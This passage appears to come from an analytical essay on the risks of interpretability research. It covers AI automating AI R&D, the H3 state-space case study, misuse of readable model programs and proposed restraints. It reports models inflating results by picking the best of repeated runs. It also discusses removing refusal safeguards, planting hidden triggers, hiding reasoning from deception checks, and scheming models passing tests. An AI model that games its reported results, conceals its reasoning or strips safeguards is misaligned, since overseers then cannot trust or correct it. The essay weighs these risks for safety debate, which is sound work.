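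*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of how close current systems are to completing the loop alone. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

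| Model | Did it know of the human method? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, from training | The best score, using a partial version of the human method, but still short of the original |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes, from training | Tried the method and gave up after several poor results |

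Sol's result would be 35% on a generous reading, but its method also slowed training. Both models that had to invent a method also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and picking good ones. This can make a useless method look successful. If scores vary by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will typically be 1.5 points above the average, even if nothing has improved.

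MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a similar failure on broader questions. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and recommended rejection. The agents judged poorly what was worth publishing and couldn't recover when a research design failed.

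They do better when the target is a single number. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports on a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, while the newer Claude Fable added new ideas to a stronger existing recipe.

AI systems that can't yet do research alone may still make human researchers much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR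 included other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that public models' abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

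The feedback loop that AISI describes has partly formed, although complete reverse engineering is still far off. A readable program therefore seems less decisive, because forbidding one would not stop AI from accelerating AI research. But people could intervene more easily in a training run, which occupies many chips for a long time and so gives developers something to measure and a chance to stop. A system that improved itself by editing code might not need as many chips or as much time.

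An AI system good enough at research to accelerate AI progress by the ordinary route could presumably also do interpretability research. If so, self-rewriting might arrive late in the process and increase an acceleration that had already begun.

### Insight that speeds up AI development

People could also use a readable program to build stronger AI. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports the field but warns that doing all of its research in public may not remain safe. Soares guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI, and that secrecy would hinder a field that needed to grow. But if the field ever understands models well enough to make an important difference to safety, Soares expects it to stumble on serious ways to strengthen them first,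 so researchers would need to stop publishing before then.

The argument assumes that the understanding needed to align models would also help people build stronger ones. In Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), which collects several researchers' views, Bushnaq said that to align models and detect deception, people would probably need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand that was roughly as good as GPT-2. Bushnaq thought anyone who understood them that well could probably also build much stronger models, since researchers had found the current designs largely by guesswork. A commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs.

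Nicholas Kross argued in May 2023 that research showing how a model works, without giving people a reliable way to change it, is dangerous because developers will use it to make their models more capable.

Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that interpretability could help developers by directly revealing a better design, suggesting an idea that others then develop, or providing tools that make experiments faster. For example, a developer who could see whether a model had learned a concept would not need to finish training and test it. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more readable that had also made them more capable. But they expected a few discoveries to matter far more than the rest, so a long record of harmless papers would be weak evidence that the next one would be harmless. A full solution to superposition, for instance, might both reveal a model's features and cut the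 cost of running transformers tenfold.

One reply is that most progress in AI has come from larger models and trial and error, not from understanding. Stephen Casper, whose views also appear in the collection, pointed out that methods for making networks readable usually make them weaker, as later happened with sparse transformers. A commenter on Soares's post relayed the counterargument that trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow, so developers may turn to interpretability for guidance.

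Both sides also point out that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe. One commenter argued that publishing therefore helps safety more, because a small field gains most from each new result. Another argued that the larger field would make more use of whatever was published. Suppose 1,000 people work on capabilities and 20 on safety. If a discovery saves each field ten years of one person's work, it saves each safety researcher half a year and each capabilities researcher less than four days. If it instead saves every person a month, both fields advance by the same proportion, and safety research gains no relative advantage. Which case is closer to the truth probably varies by discovery.

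### The Hungry Hungry Hippos case

The best-documented example of interpretability helping developers is H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a language model design from researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo. H3 is a kind of state space model, which keeps a running summary of a text as it reads. Doubling the length of the text slightly more than doubles the work for a state space model, but roughly quadruples the number of comparisons in a transformer, which compares every token with the earlier ones. State space models were therefore promising for long texts, but they predicted language worse than transformers.

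To find out what these models lacked, Fu and colleagues drew on earlier work at Anthropic on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. The Anthropic researchers had argued that this ability accounts for most of what a transformer picks up from its prompt. Fu and colleagues designed two small tests of it. In one, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In the other, it reads a list of pairs and then a repeated letter, as in "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", and has to answer "2", because 2 followed the earlier a.

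The older state space models did badly, so the researchers designed a layer with the missing abilities. It can handle the pair "a 2" as follows:

1. One part remembers the previous token, so when the model reads 2, this part holds a.
2. A multiplication lets 2 into a longer-lasting memory because it came just after a.
3. The memory keeps 2 while the model reads the other pairs.
4. When a appears again, a second multiplication releases the 2.

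The table gives results for the two tests and for predicting ordinary web text. Lower perplexity is better. S4D and Gated State Spaces are the older designs.

| Design | Marker test | Pairs test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
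| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

On its own, H3 cut the gap to the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4. The hybrid with two attention layers beat the transformer by one point, which surprised the researchers. But an older design that had failed both tests came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid once it had the same two attention layers. Nearly all of the hybrid's advantage was therefore available without the new layer. Fu and colleagues later trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, which beat transformers on most tasks in a standard set of language tests.

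Hobbhahn and Chan confirmed with the researchers that the work on induction heads was a core motivation. The researchers learned from it what to test and why the test mattered. The rest of the project drew on years of research into state space models and on less compute-intensive forms of attention, and its speed depended on new software unrelated to interpretability. So interpretability did contribute, mainly by helping the researchers focus on a specific weakness.

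Participants debated the case in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post from September 2023. The post also mentions Hyena, a later design that built on H3 and cited the same work on induction heads. One participant knew of no advance of this kind that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and expected most hand-designed structure to lose its value as models grew. That judgement is now somewhat dated, because later state space models such as Mamba built on H3, and some commercial language models combine state space layers with attention. It is hard to say how much of their performance comes from the study of induction heads.

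The example can be seen as a warning or a success, depending on what one wants from the field. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a reply to people who consider interpretability useless, lists the better state space models among the field's successes. The discovery behind H3 concerned one behaviour of one kind of attention head. A complete description of a large model would cover a great many such behaviours and explain how they fit together, so it could be far more useful to developers.

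### Changing a program for harmful ends

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. A complete readable program would label the computation behind a refusal, which is unlabelled in an ordinary network, and show what else depends on it. Someone with the program could therefore weaken a safeguard with less effort and less damage to the model's other abilities, or add harmful behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The program might also contain dangerous knowledge in a form that a person could look up directly, avoiding the model's refusals.

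An AI system's reasoning can also be sensitive. One commenter on *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* noted that a system may consider dangerous information while forming an ethical plan. For example, a system planning how to prevent an attack may first work out how the attack would succeed. The commenter suggested encrypting such reasoning, but this would also hide it from anyone checking the system for deception.

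The misuse argument assumes that people who would misuse the program can get it, and that changing the network is much harder than changing the program. The second assumption is doubtful for models whose weights are public, because people can already retrain those. For other models, the company could guard the program as closely as the weights. Misuse is therefore a stronger reason against publishing a powerful model's program than against writing it.

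Readable code would also help defenders. Before releasing a model, its developers could find and delete dangerous knowledge. They could compare two versions line by line to find a harmful addition, as programmers do with ordinary software. With only the weights, GPT-6 Astra never worked out what would trigger a poisoned model or what the model would then do. But making a program public would still favor attackers, because defenders can correct their own copies but cannot recall everyone else's.

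### Proposed restraints and practice in 2026

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* proposes that no AI system should ever examine its own weights, and that no intelligent, general-purpose system should automate interpretability research. Narrow tools would remain acceptable. Developers should also teach their systems not to expand their own abilities, and should not use interpretability to make models stronger until people understand what they are doing. The paper also calls, as Soares does, for research to become private once it makes real headway.

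| Proposed restraint | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AI system examines its own weights | Researchers give AI systems the weights of other networks to read, edit and translate into code |
| General-purpose AI does not automate interpretability | AI agents write descriptions of neurons and carry out investigations, and some teams want to use far more of them |
| Interpretability does not serve to strengthen models | Researchers use it for safety and to improve performance |
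| Important insights stay private | Researchers publish much of their interpretability work, while companies withhold details of how they make models more capable |

A ban on self-inspection is hard to define. One commenter asked what would happen if the system trained a twin of itself and studied that. Another replied that the twin would have different weights and perhaps different goals, so studying it would be less useful. The author wants the ban to cover every copy of a system but hasn't said how similar another model must be to count. Even research on small, unrelated models could teach a system something about itself if trained networks share many patterns, which is an assumption behind Gao's plan to work upwards from GPT-1.

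A developer could enforce the narrowest form of the rule by controlling which systems can open the weight files. A strict ban on automating interpretability would be much more restrictive and could make the program impossible to finish. People would have to write it themselves, and even an optimistic estimate of its length suggests that they would need AI to complete it.

Soares proposes a middle course between full publication and secrecy, in which researchers at different organisations would share results freely within a network whose members promised not to use them to advance capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest matching the audience to the risk. They would first show a finding with large implications for how to build models to a few trusted people, because nobody can reliably withdraw an idea from the internet. Another circuit in a familiar model could go straight to a conference.

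Secrecy would slow safety research as well. One commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* argued that the field produces tools as well as insights, and that tools become good when thousands of people use them, complain and make small fixes. The commenter would rather have AI advance six months faster if everyone could easily look inside their models. Another feared that cautious researchers would stop publishing, leaving only those least worried about alignment to publish. Nanda thought that barriers to sharing would be very harmful to a young field, and that a large academic community was worth giving developers some help.

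Companies have been most secretive about capability research, which Soares also thought more important to keep secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have METR's conclusions about an important danger without much of the evidence behind them. If companies applied the same policy to interpretability, outsiders would have to take a company's word that its model hid nothing.

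### The case that detecting deception matters more

Supporters of the research argue that people may face a worse danger without it, because a scheming model could pass every test. If undetected deception is the most likely cause of a catastrophe, slowing developers down slightly is not worth giving up the best means of detecting it. Hobbhahn and Chan consider this a plausible reason to publish some work even when it also helps developers.

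In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger reports Olah's hope that better understanding would let people design AI systems deliberately, instead of trying many techniques and keeping whatever scores well. Designers who knew why a system worked would have a better idea of when it would fail. If deliberate design replaced some of the progress that now comes from scale and trial and error, models could become both stronger and easier to understand. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post was less hopeful, because someone could build a system from well-understood parts and still not understand the whole.

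Nanda accepts that interpretability good enough to be valuable for safety would probably help developers too, but considers it far better on balance than most work on capabilities. Many people in the field would otherwise work directly on making AI more powerful. Moving them to interpretability helps even if some of their results also help developers.

Even *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* says there is probably a "sweet spot" where people understand enough to detect deceit but an AI system cannot yet rewrite itself. Anthropic's monitors come closer to this than a complete description would, because they do not explain how a model computes anything and so offer little help to a system trying to rewrite its own algorithms.

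If a few reliable signs are enough to catch a model that is good at deception, developers can stop far short of a readable program and avoid most of the dangers described here. But if Bushnaq is right that detection requires knowing a model nearly well enough to write it by hand, people would reach a dangerous level of understanding at about the same time as a useful one.
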